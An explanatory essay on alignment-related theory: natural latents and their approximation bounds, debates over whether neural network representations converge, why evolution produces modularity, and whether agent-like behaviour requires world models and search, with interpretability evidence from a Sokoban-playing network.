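For a fixed value of $\Lambda$, the batches are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

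Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the two batches, and each uses a latent that mediates between the batches. If Alice's latent is also redundant, the theorem implies that she can work it out from Bob's, whatever his is. Only redundancy guarantees this, because Bob's latent might be the complete record of either batch, which is trivially a mediator. Alice must therefore be able to work out her latent from each record alone. If both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's. Nayebi's corollary about matching memories required both agents to store nothing superfluous, but here Alice can work out her latent from Bob's however much extra information he stores.

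### How approximation errors enter

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose the readings of two thermometers follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99. They share 2.8 bits of information and agree 95% of the time about whether the day is warmer than average. But *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that two such variables have no information in common that can be recovered exactly from each one alone, unless their correlation is perfect. A theorem about exact latents would therefore rarely apply to real measurements.

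Wentworth and Lorell measure each failure in bits. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the batches still share once you know $\Lambda$. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that can remain after you have seen one batch. The theorem then becomes

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

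In the worked example, a coin is tossed in two batches, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. $\Lambda$ is the bias, and $\Lambda'$ is whether most of the tosses in the first batch came up heads. The mediation error is zero. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, except when the coin is nearly fair, so the redundancy error is only 0.058 bits. The bias must therefore determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits, and the true figure is about 0.04 bits.

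The majority is easy to recover but is a poor mediator, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits the two batches share. More detailed summaries account for more of this shared information but are harder to recover from the other batch.

| Summary of the first batch | Uncertainty about it after seeing the second batch | Information the batches still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most tosses were heads | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
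| Percentage of heads, in ten equal bands | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 bits | 0 |

The exact bias fails the redundancy condition badly by this measure, since no finite number of tosses determines it to every decimal place. Wentworth and Lorell have therefore also studied a weaker condition, which defines a "stochastic" natural latent. One batch needn't determine the latent, but the other must add little information about it once you have seen the first. For the bias, a second batch of equal length adds about half a bit, however long the batches are. The information that the batches share grows with their length, from 3.9 bits for 1,000 tosses each to 8.9 for a million, so the error becomes less important.

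If a stochastic latent has a small enough error, there is also a good deterministic latent, meaning a summary that either batch nearly determines. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof of this, but one step turned out to be invalid. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, produced with language models and checked in the proof language Lean. It shows that some deterministic summary always has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. Other contributors have reduced the multiplier to 96 and shown that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

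For the coin, the total error is 1 bit for the bias and 1.4 bits for the ten bands, so the multiplier is small. The general guarantee is much weaker: if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.05 bits, some deterministic summary has an error below 4.8 bits. With batches of 1,000 tosses, that guarantee would be useless, because even a summary containing no information would have an error of only 3.9 bits.

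### Objections about encoding and choice of variables

The error bounds answer the critics' complaint about infinite limits, but two of their other objections still stand. The first is that information theory doesn't account for how an agent encodes what it knows. A message and its encrypted version contain the same information, so by these definitions they are the same variable, but nobody without the key can get from one to the other. Alice's latent may therefore be a function of Bob's that she could never compute. Wentworth accepted this point entirely. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it, which matters for his hope that people will be able to find their own concepts inside AI systems.

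The critics also pointed out that natural latents depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two boats, tied loosely together, drift with the tide. Each boat's position reveals roughly where the other is, so the location of the pair is close to a natural latent. But you can also describe the boats by their midpoint and the gap between them, and these two numbers may be independent, in which case there is nothing for a latent to summarise.

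Wentworth replied that physics favours some divisions, since nearby things interact and distant things mostly don't, and an agent's senses reflect this. One of the critics remained sceptical because physicists routinely describe systems by their centre of mass. The 2025 theorems don't settle the question because they assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide their observations.

### The missing selection theorem

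Under the theorem, agents that meet certain conditions must have matching latents. A selection theorem would have to show that selection produces such agents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that it does. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that each observation determines, so a system that can't rely on any single observation should tend to track it.

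As in the earlier example with three coin tosses, a single kind of bet may require only one bit from the first batch, while varied bets require the exact number of heads. Here that number takes about 10 bits, of which only 3.9 concern the second batch. If memory use is penalised, two gamblers with different stakes may round the number to different bands, and neither gambler's band would determine the other's. A selection theorem would therefore need assumptions about the tasks and the penalty on memory, as well as a world that contains good natural latents.

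### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell regard existing neural networks as good evidence that concepts converge, and cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. Others have found the evidence much weaker.

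Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly, then counted how many of those pictures' captions were also among the ten that the language model represents most similarly to the original caption. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that for one pair of networks the average overlap was 1.35 out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks.

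Koepke and colleagues suspected that the networks agreed because the collection had so few pictures. If it contains only one other car, that car will be the nearest neighbour of a car in both networks. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the overlap fell from 1.35 shared neighbours per picture to 0.08. In a collection with many cars, a car's nearest neighbour may be one in the same pose for a vision network and one of the same make for a language model. Pairs of networks that both learned from pictures, or both from text, kept their agreement in the larger collections. The overlap between vision networks and language models also held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer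 captions close the gap.

This is a serious problem for the idea of a single shared representation, but less so for natural latents. If a caption says only "a red car" and the picture also shows the car's pose, the pose isn't redundant between them, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the language model to represent it. Roughly, one would expect the models to agree on what both sources reveal and disagree on the rest.

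Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different fault in the measurements. Some similarity scores compare all the distances between items at once, and these rise by chance when networks have more units per layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to give deeper networks higher scores because they have more pairs. More capable models are usually larger, so chance alone can make similarity appear to rise with capability.

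To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and measured the scores for unrelated pictures and captions. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was scored with a standard global measure, but stayed near 0.85 when it was scored by the overlap of nearest neighbours. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close together but not on how far apart things are.

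*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Networks might also agree on a global structure that ignores exact distances, such as the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins every item. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the links that two networks' trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours.

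Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from features of the individual models, without comparing them with a vision network. When they compared networks at a fixed layer instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

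### Shared world or shared upbringing?

Most modern networks have similar architectures, and engineers train them by similar methods on data that people selected. Even perfect agreement between networks therefore wouldn't prove that the structure of the world made it inevitable. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their agreement must come from their architecture and from receiving the same inputs. This is a good reason to doubt that high similarity between two language models reflects what they have learned about the world. It is a weaker objection to the comparison of pictures with captions, where the inputs differ.

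Shared data are harder to rule out as an explanation in that comparison. People took the photographs, chose the subjects and wrote the captions, and some of the vision networks learned from human labels or captions. If a language model and a vision network both treat cars as a category, both may have learned that category from human data. That would support the claim that AI systems learn human concepts, but not the claim that any intelligent system would arrive at them independently.

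The training method can also produce agreement. Ziyin and Chuang analyse networks whose layers only multiply and add. Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random samples), end up with the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. They agree because stochastic gradient descent favours particular solutions. Most of the solutions that fit the data equally well don't match in this way, so success at the task isn't enough to make the networks agree. The proof also suggests at least six ways to break the agreement.

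Shi and colleagues give a simple reason why data alone may not lead separately trained networks to the same representation. Suppose a network compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. You can stretch the code in one direction and have the final layer undo the stretch, and the reconstruction will be just as good. Performance therefore doesn't determine the distances between codes, so only the training procedure can make them match from one run to the next. In another simple model, they proved that training with two different objectives gives the distances the same order but not the same values. Experiments confirmed the main predictions in these models, but several failed in ordinary trained networks, which don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

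A shared architecture doesn't guarantee agreement either. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported in 2023 that small networks trained on an algebra task learned different representations from one run to the next, even when the architecture, the data and the order of the data were the same.

### Convergent evolution

Evolution offers a comparison that doesn't involve human captions. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, from ancestors with much simpler light-sensitive organs. The same laws of optics apply to both, and a lens is one of the few good ways to form a bright, sharp image. The nerve fibres of a vertebrate eye run across the front of the retina and leave through a blind spot, while those of an octopus eye leave from behind. However, both lineages inherited related light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor, and this shared inheritance can make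 some solutions easier to reach, as a shared architecture can in machine learning.

Animals that live in the same world don't necessarily sense the same variables, either. Most people have three types of colour receptor, while many birds have four and can see ultraviolet. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's consists largely of warmth, and a bat's of echoes. *Convergence Without Understanding* adds that even where visual processing is similar, the systems that use it for planning and movement differ greatly between species.

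Hearing gives better evidence than eyes that separately evolved brains compute the same variable, because similar eyes don't show what the brains compute. Birds and mammals evolved eardrums separately, and both locate sounds partly by the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, which is at most about 0.7 milliseconds for a person. This delay depends only on the direction of the sound, the speed of sound and the size of the head, so any animal with two ears can use it. Barn owls represent it with a map in which different neurons respond to different delays. Small mammals such as gerbils appear to compare the overall activity of two large groups of neurons instead. Both represent the same delay, but a probe designed to find the owl's map would not find it in a gerbil.

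## When does selection produce separate internal parts?

Barn owls and gerbils represent the same delay with differently arranged neurons, so knowing which variables a system represents doesn't tell us how it is organised internally. A system is modular if it has parts that do most of their computation internally and affect one another through only a few variables. Nayebi's informational modularity is a weaker property, which a network without such parts could have.

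Organisms are modular at many scales. Wentworth (2019), in *Evolution of Modularity*, notes that the subunits of a protein keep working when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and that changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. However, simulated evolution usually produces systems that are not modular. Wentworth wanted to know what real evolution has that the simulations lack.

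### Measuring modularity

The most common measure comes from the study of networks. Divide a network with $L$ links into groups, and let $l_s$ be the number of links inside group $s$ and $d_s$ the number of link-ends attached to its members. Then

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if every member kept its number of links but the links ran between random members. The modularity of the network is the largest value of $Q$ over all possible divisions.

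For example, two trios of friends connected by one friendship have seven links, and $Q$ is 0.36. If each person instead has one friend in the other trio, there are nine links and $Q$ falls to 0.17. If all six people know one another, no division scores higher than treating them as one group, which gives a $Q$ of zero.

### Goals that share parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modularity evolves when goals change but keep the same components. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs, and switched every 20 generations between two goals:

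- (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)
- (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A circuit that meets the first goal perfectly gives the wrong answer for the second on eight of the 16 possible input combinations. But if the circuit has one part for each XOR and a third part that combines their answers, only the third part has to change to meet the second goal.

Circuits that evolved towards a fixed goal were tangled, while those that evolved under switching goals had separate parts matching the sub-problems the goals shared. The latter also reached a given level of performance in fewer generations.

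Kashtan and Alon reported the same effect in small neural networks that took an eight-pixel "retina" as input. The networks had to detect certain patterns on the left and right halves, and the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right". Researchers on a modularity project tried to replicate this in 2022 and mostly failed. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection strategy they tried. They had used a simpler way of choosing parents than the original, but thought that a general effect shouldn't depend on such details.

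They suggested that repeated switching between the same two goals might favour networks fine-tuned for that one switch. Suppose a non-modular network computes both answers and uses a single weight to select which one to output. It can adapt to the switch with one mutation, as quickly as any modular network, but that weight wouldn't help it adapt if the next goal were "left but not right". To avoid this, the researchers proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-problems. They also acknowledged that their version of evolution might have been unable to find the modular solutions at all. An independent experiment on the same retina task gives some support to this second explanation, because alternating goals did produce modular networks there.

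### A cost on connections

That experiment comes from *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), which mainly tested a different explanation. An organism uses resources to build connections, maintain them and send signals along them, so selection may favour networks with fewer and shorter connections, and modularity could be a side effect.

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed at "left and right" for 25,000 generations. In half of their 100 runs, selection depended only on performance on the 256 possible patterns. In the other half, selection also penalised long connections, but only a quarter of the time. They then switched networks with perfect scores from each group to the other goal and counted the generations they needed to adapt.

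| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found perfect networks across the whole range of modularity, but the high-performing networks with the least wiring were all highly modular. If modular and non-modular networks can both perform perfectly at a fixed task, a theorem that assumes only high performance at such a task can't conclude that the selected networks are modular. It needs another assumption, such as changing goals, a penalty on connections, or a search process that finds some solutions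 more easily than others.

The result didn't depend on the left-hand inputs being close together. With the inputs in random positions, $Q$ was still 0.35, and a penalty on the number of connections worked about as well as one on their length. The penalty also raised $Q$, though by less, on a task with no separate sub-problems. So part of the increase comes from sparse wiring alone, and a high $Q$ doesn't prove that the modules correspond to parts of the task.

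Another group found the same effect of connection costs when optimising the layout of computer chips. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga et al., 2016) found that connection costs also lead evolving networks to nest smaller modules inside larger ones. The evidence was weaker for networks that learn instead of evolving. An earlier study produced modules by penalising long connections under one learning algorithm, but the effect didn't appear under others.

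Wiring clearly uses up a brain's resources. It is less clear what would limit connections in a network of genes, although Clune and colleagues suggest that a gene has room for only so many regulators. Nobody knows, either, how many natural environments change often enough, and in the right way, for the theory of changing goals to apply. In the retina experiments, combining changing goals with selection for fewer connections produced more modularity than either did alone.

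### Are broad optima modular?

Wentworth looked for a more general explanation of modularity in the breadth of optima. If modular designs sit at broader optima, selection in small steps should favour them even when goals stay fixed and connections carry no penalty.

His first argument is based on counting parameters. Suppose a module has 100 parameters and passes three numbers to the rest of the system. Holding those numbers fixed for any one input imposes three constraints, so the module can change slightly in at least 97 independent directions without affecting anything outside it. This count overestimates the module's freedom, because its outputs have to be right for every input. Fifty unrelated inputs would impose 150 constraints, which is more than the number of parameters.

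One commenter pointed out that a whole network is itself a module with many parameters and a narrow output. A non-modular network with 200 parameters and three outputs has at least 197 free directions for one input, and so does a network of the same size made of two modules. Fixing the signals between the two modules only adds constraints. The argument therefore explains why networks with many parameters have broad optima, but not why modular networks should have broader optima than non-modular ones.

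Wentworth's second argument is that a mutation in a modular system usually damages one module and leaves the others working, which limits the harm if the system can cope without that module. A commenter objected that modular body plans seem to have almost the opposite advantage, because they let a small mutation make a large change that isn't necessarily harmful, such as adding a body segment.

### The argument from second derivatives

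The third argument was the most mathematical. Let $x$ and $y$ be small changes to two parameters of a system at its optimum. The performance lost is approximately

$$\tfrac12\left(h_{11}x^2 + 2h_{12}xy + h_{22}y^2\right),$$

where $h_{11}$ and $h_{22}$ give the curvature along each parameter and $h_{12}$ measures how far they interact. These numbers form a matrix, the Hessian, with determinant $h_{11}h_{22} - h_{12}^2$. Wentworth noted that the determinant is largest when the interaction is zero. He took a large determinant to mean a broad optimum, and concluded that optima are broadest when parameters in different modules hardly interact.

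But a large determinant means a narrow optimum. The area of the region where the loss stays below $\epsilon$ is

$$\frac{2\pi\epsilon}{\sqrt{h_{11}h_{22} - h_{12}^2}}.$$

If both curvatures are 1, an interaction of 0.9 lowers the determinant from 1 to 0.19, which makes the area $1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.3$ times as large. Interaction broadens the optimum because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other. Raising $x$ by 1 and lowering $y$ by 1 reduces performance by 1 unit without the interaction, but by only 0.1 with it. Similarly, two cooks can correct each other's salting mistakes only if they share a pot.

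When a commenter questioned the argument, Wentworth replied that he had plausibly made a sign error and that the whole argument might be exactly wrong. He wondered whether he had held the wrong matrix entries fixed.

A possible repair suggested in the discussion was to use the inverse of the Hessian. A large determinant of the inverse does mean a broad optimum, but the proposal also assumed that the inverse has basically the same off-diagonal entries as the Hessian, which is false in the example. There the inverse has diagonal entries of 5.26 and off-diagonal entries of −4.74, and its determinant is 5.26, compared with 1 when there is no interaction. Using the inverse therefore leads to the same conclusion as before, that interaction broadens the optimum.

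The repair works only if we hold the diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian fixed. These entries measure how far each parameter can vary when the other can change to compensate. The diagonal entries of the Hessian itself measure how sharply performance falls when one parameter changes alone. The table compares areas for the same strength of interaction, with the area without interaction set to 1.

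| Held fixed | Area with an interaction of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Curvature when one parameter changes alone | 2.3 |
| Range of each parameter when the other compensates | 0.44 |

There is no mathematical reason to prefer either comparison, and no reason to expect selection to hold either quantity fixed while it changes the interaction. Saving the argument would require showing that real modular and tangled solutions differ in the second way.

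### The search for a theorem

Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague began the 2022 project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, with Wentworth as their mentor. They hoped to settle such questions eventually by proving a selection theorem that specifies exactly when modularity arises in any kind of system. They first needed to define modularity in the environment and in the network.

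Under one proposed definition, a change of goal is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that differ only in the parameters of one module. If that module contains a tenth of the parameters, adapting to the change means searching a tenth as many dimensions. A commenter pointed out that a network may need only 10% of its parameters for any task, and if those count as the module, every change of goal is modular. Even if the definition excluded this case, it would require only that a modular solution exist, and selection may still find a different one.

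For the network, the researchers were dissatisfied with $Q$ because it counts connections without measuring what passes along them, and two strong connections may always cancel out. Mutual information can be high even between parts that never communicate. If one part of a network counts the ducks in a picture and another counts the shadows, the two counts will share information because ducks cast shadows. The researchers therefore proposed giving one part values that don't match the current picture and measuring how much the other part responds. They hadn't yet tested this beyond a simple thought experiment.

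The project's fifth post, in August 2022, was about what makes an optimum broad. If a network fits its data perfectly, the curvature of the loss depends on how changes to the parameters alter the network's outputs. The optimum is broader when these effects are small or duplicate one another. For example, the model $a + bx + c$ has three parameters but only two independent effects, since you can raise $a$ and lower $c$ by the same amount without changing any output. This doesn't show that modular networks have broader optima. In the example, the breadth comes from two parameters that interact completely. Enthusiasm for breadth as a guide to how well networks generalise has since faded, as *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* recounts.

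Bushnaq later returned to the counting argument and improved it with Mendel and colleagues in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They ask whether the free directions in a network interfere with one another. Suppose a lamp has two switches in series and must stay off. If both switches are off, you can flip either one, but not both. Similarly, when both parameters in the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ are zero, you can change either one without increasing the loss, but not both. Together they therefore provide one degree of freedom instead of two.

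If two modules don't communicate, their free directions can't interfere with each other, so their degrees of freedom add up. Each variable that passes between the modules can remove some of this freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that the amount removed depends on the logarithm of the connection's strength. If a loss of one in a million counts as negligible, two connections of strength 0.03 remove about as much freedom as one of strength 1. They suggest finding modules by dividing the network so that the connections between parts remove the least freedom in total.

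This avoids the objection about treating the whole network as one module, but the argument is still heuristic. Bushnaq and colleagues count only changes that don't alter the connections between modules, and they don't know what the remaining changes contribute. Non-modular solutions might also far outnumber modular ones, and the broadest of them might be broader than any modular solution. They therefore couldn't conclude that more modular networks reliably have broader optima.

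The general theorem that the 2022 project was looking for doesn't seem to exist yet. According to LessWrong's *Modularity*, as of February 2025 no explanation of why evolution produces modules was universally accepted. In 2026, LessWrong's list of posts on selection theorems had only one entry about modularity theorems, the project's own introduction, although a proof in a biology or machine-learning journal could easily be missing from a forum's list.

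## Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like machinery?

A theorem about modularity would show that a selected system has separate parts, but not what those parts do. People usually imagine a capable agent as having a model of the world, a representation of its goals, and a process that searches for a plan to achieve them. A system with these parts has agent-like structure. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. His question is the earliest post collected on LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page.

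Garrabrant knew that a big enough table of stored responses could imitate any agent. He suggested that producing such a table might require a real agent, in which case the agent-like structure would be in the table's history. Wentworth included the question of whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like machinery in his 2021 list of questions selection theorems might settle, and looked for an answer inside the system itself.

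### A prize for a proof

In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered \$5,000 to anyone who could state the claim precisely and prove it before Wentworth did. The claim is that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches one as, for example, models get larger. A disproof could also win if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker claim. The prize was due to fall to zero over about a year.

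*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) describes what would count as a search process and a world model. A search process takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. It doesn't have to list every action and check the consequences, but the goal and the plan must carry all the information that passes between the search process and the rest of the system. The route planner in a delivery van is roughly like this, since the driver enters an address and gets back a route. A world model is a data structure that represents the world. New observations update it, and the search process can query it.

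Wentworth does not count a proof that a system merely acts as though it had these parts, and he says so explicitly about the coherence theorems and the Good Regulator theorem. The same rule excludes the result of Richens and colleagues, who recover a world model from an agent's choices. Their original setting would also be too simple for him, because it has no hidden states.

He set a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out every such framework. For example, he expected somebody to treat agents as arbitrary computer programs and cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide what such programs do. He wouldn't accept this, because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs.

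This asymmetry makes the claim hard to refute. Wentworth said he wouldn't be surprised if a counterexample only showed him that the problem statement was missing a condition. He had meant that the system must steer the world *robustly*, but Kwa's statement left that word out. The commenter Alex Flint pointed out that a virus can steer a whole population into coughing without a plan, and Adam Jermyn replied that the virus succeeds only until immune systems or vaccines catch up with it. Thane Ruthenis compared an ordinary thermostat with one that could hold a room's temperature while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it.

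### Altair's filter

Alex Altair led a team that worked on the problem at AI Safety Camp in 2024. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024), he breaks it into steps:

1. Choose a class of policies and a varied class of environments.
2. Run every policy in every environment for $t$ steps, and give each policy an overall score.
3. Discard policies that score more than $\varepsilon$ below the ideal.
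4. Discard policies whose description is longer than $L$ bits.
5. Measure how much agent-like structure each survivor $\pi$ has, on a scale $s(\pi)$ from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

The hope is to find a function $f$ such that every survivor satisfies

$$s(\pi) \;\ge\; f(t, \varepsilon, L),$$

and $f$ rises towards 1 as the runs get longer, the standard gets stricter and the length limit gets tighter. The limit can't go below the length of an ideal agent, since there might then be no survivors. Given such a function, you could take a neural network's size, running time and performance, and calculate the least agent-like structure it must have.

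Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because he has given the objects type signatures but not definitions. The hardest to define is probably $s$, the amount of agent-like structure. He also thinks it possible that a set of policies could perform perfectly in the limit with no agent-like structure, and he would find a proof of that just as exciting.

### Ruling out lookup tables

The limit on length is meant to exclude lookup tables. If a policy makes 20 observations, each with two possible values, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible histories, and a table needs a row for each. After 300 observations it would need about $2 \times 10^{90}$ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. By contrast, a program that repeats its observation from 20 steps earlier takes a few lines, however long it runs.

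Alfred Harwood worked out how small a table can be in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025). He allows the table to use the best possible code for its inputs and outputs. If it has $M$ entries in total, and entry $i$ appears $n_i$ times, its length in bits is at least

$$\sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{M}{n_i}.$$

With a million histories and two equally common actions, each history takes 21 bits and each action takes two. The whole table needs about 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes. If a smaller program responds correctly to every history, it isn't a lookup table. Far fewer tests are often enough to rule out a table. For example, a 10,000-bit program that gives correct answers to 502 inputs is too short to be a table if all the inputs and answers are different.

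Harwood calls this a very weak selection theorem. It draws a conclusion about structure from behaviour and an assumption about the program's length, but the conclusion is only that the program isn't a table. That conclusion also depends on his definition of a table as storing both inputs and outputs. Listing the actions in a fixed order removes the need to store the histories, so about a million bits are enough.

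Commenters on the post objected that most real programs mix calculation with lookup. For example, a program that squares the last digit of any whole number could calculate the digit, then look up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood agreed, but thought that a program that calculates the last digit reflects something real about the function. He cares about the difference because it affects what happens outside the tested range, where a pure table has no answer.

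### The case for search at run time

Ruling out lookup tables still leaves many kinds of program that don't search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a reason to expect search. Training can work out good responses in advance and store them, but the more varied the environments are, the less effort it can spend on each. A system that searches at run time only has to solve the cases it encounters.

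Suppose a courier can store a route in 100 bits, while a map and a method for finding routes take 100,000 bits. Storing routes takes less space if there are fewer than 1,000 journeys. A town with 200 addresses has 39,800 possible journeys, which would take about 4 million bits to store, so the map and method take much less space. But searching takes time on every trip, so a courier who drives the same ten routes every day should memorise them.

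The comparison also leaves out simple rules that are neither stored answers nor searches. Altair's example is a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall of a maze. It has no map and makes no plan, yet it solves every maze without loops, and there are infinitely many of these. To favour search, environments must therefore differ in ways that defeat simple rules, as well as being numerous. Adding loops to the mazes would do this, because the policy might then circle an island of wall forever.

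Flint's objection is harder to answer. He described an algorithm that starts with a plan and repeatedly samples possible models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that model were true, with bigger adjustments for better-scoring models. Suppose a baker is deciding how many loaves to bake. One model predicts sales of 100 and another predicts 200, and past sales fit the first model three times as well. If the cost of an error grows with its square, the plan settles at about 125 loaves, the same number a baker would reach by first working out the probability of each model. But the algorithm needs only the past sales, a way of generating models and the current plan. It never stores the probabilities or a best model.

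Flint concluded that for any agent that separates modelling from planning, there is another that eventually reaches the same plan without separating them. The second agent will generally need more computation. The table compares his algorithm with the other two awkward cases.

| Policy | Short description? | Fast? | Copes with varied environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Only if it lists every situation |
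| Keeping to the left-hand wall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flint's algorithm | Yes | No | Yes |

Altair's filter limits length and requires good performance in varied environments, so it should remove the first two policies. It doesn't limit computing time, so it could keep the third. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of his algorithm has to separate modelling from planning, but he didn't prove it.

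The theorems from earlier sections don't fill this gap. A system can have a recoverable world model, or the informational modularity that Nayebi proved, without having separate parts, let alone a search process. As of March 2026, only one post on LessWrong's list announced a new theorem in its title. It was Harwood's generalisation of the Good Regulator theorem, which is behavioural and so doesn't count under Wentworth's rule.

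### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Even without a theorem, researchers can look for plans inside trained systems. The most detailed work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on the game by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning algorithm. It solved more levels when they gave it extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

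Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a network of the same design. They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate while the player stood still.

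To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long one. They added two patterns to the network's activity, one representing that the player would never step on the short path and another directing the player down the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long path in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. A similar intervention made the player push a box the long way round in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

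A plan doesn't have to come from a search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as producing several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. The researchers' probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles early in a level, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles, and about three quarters of the early ones disappeared when the researchers made it wait six steps first. But they couldn't find any representation of how good each competing plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search in their sense.

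Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised this picture in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by working out part of the algorithm from the network's weights. They found that some channels of the network's memory act as maps of the board, each marking where boxes or the player will move in a particular direction. Connections between the channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In one such level, both routes stayed active after the researchers removed the connections responsible.

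Clearing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same main features in four other trained networks. Although the original network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, the researchers enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening its path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4.

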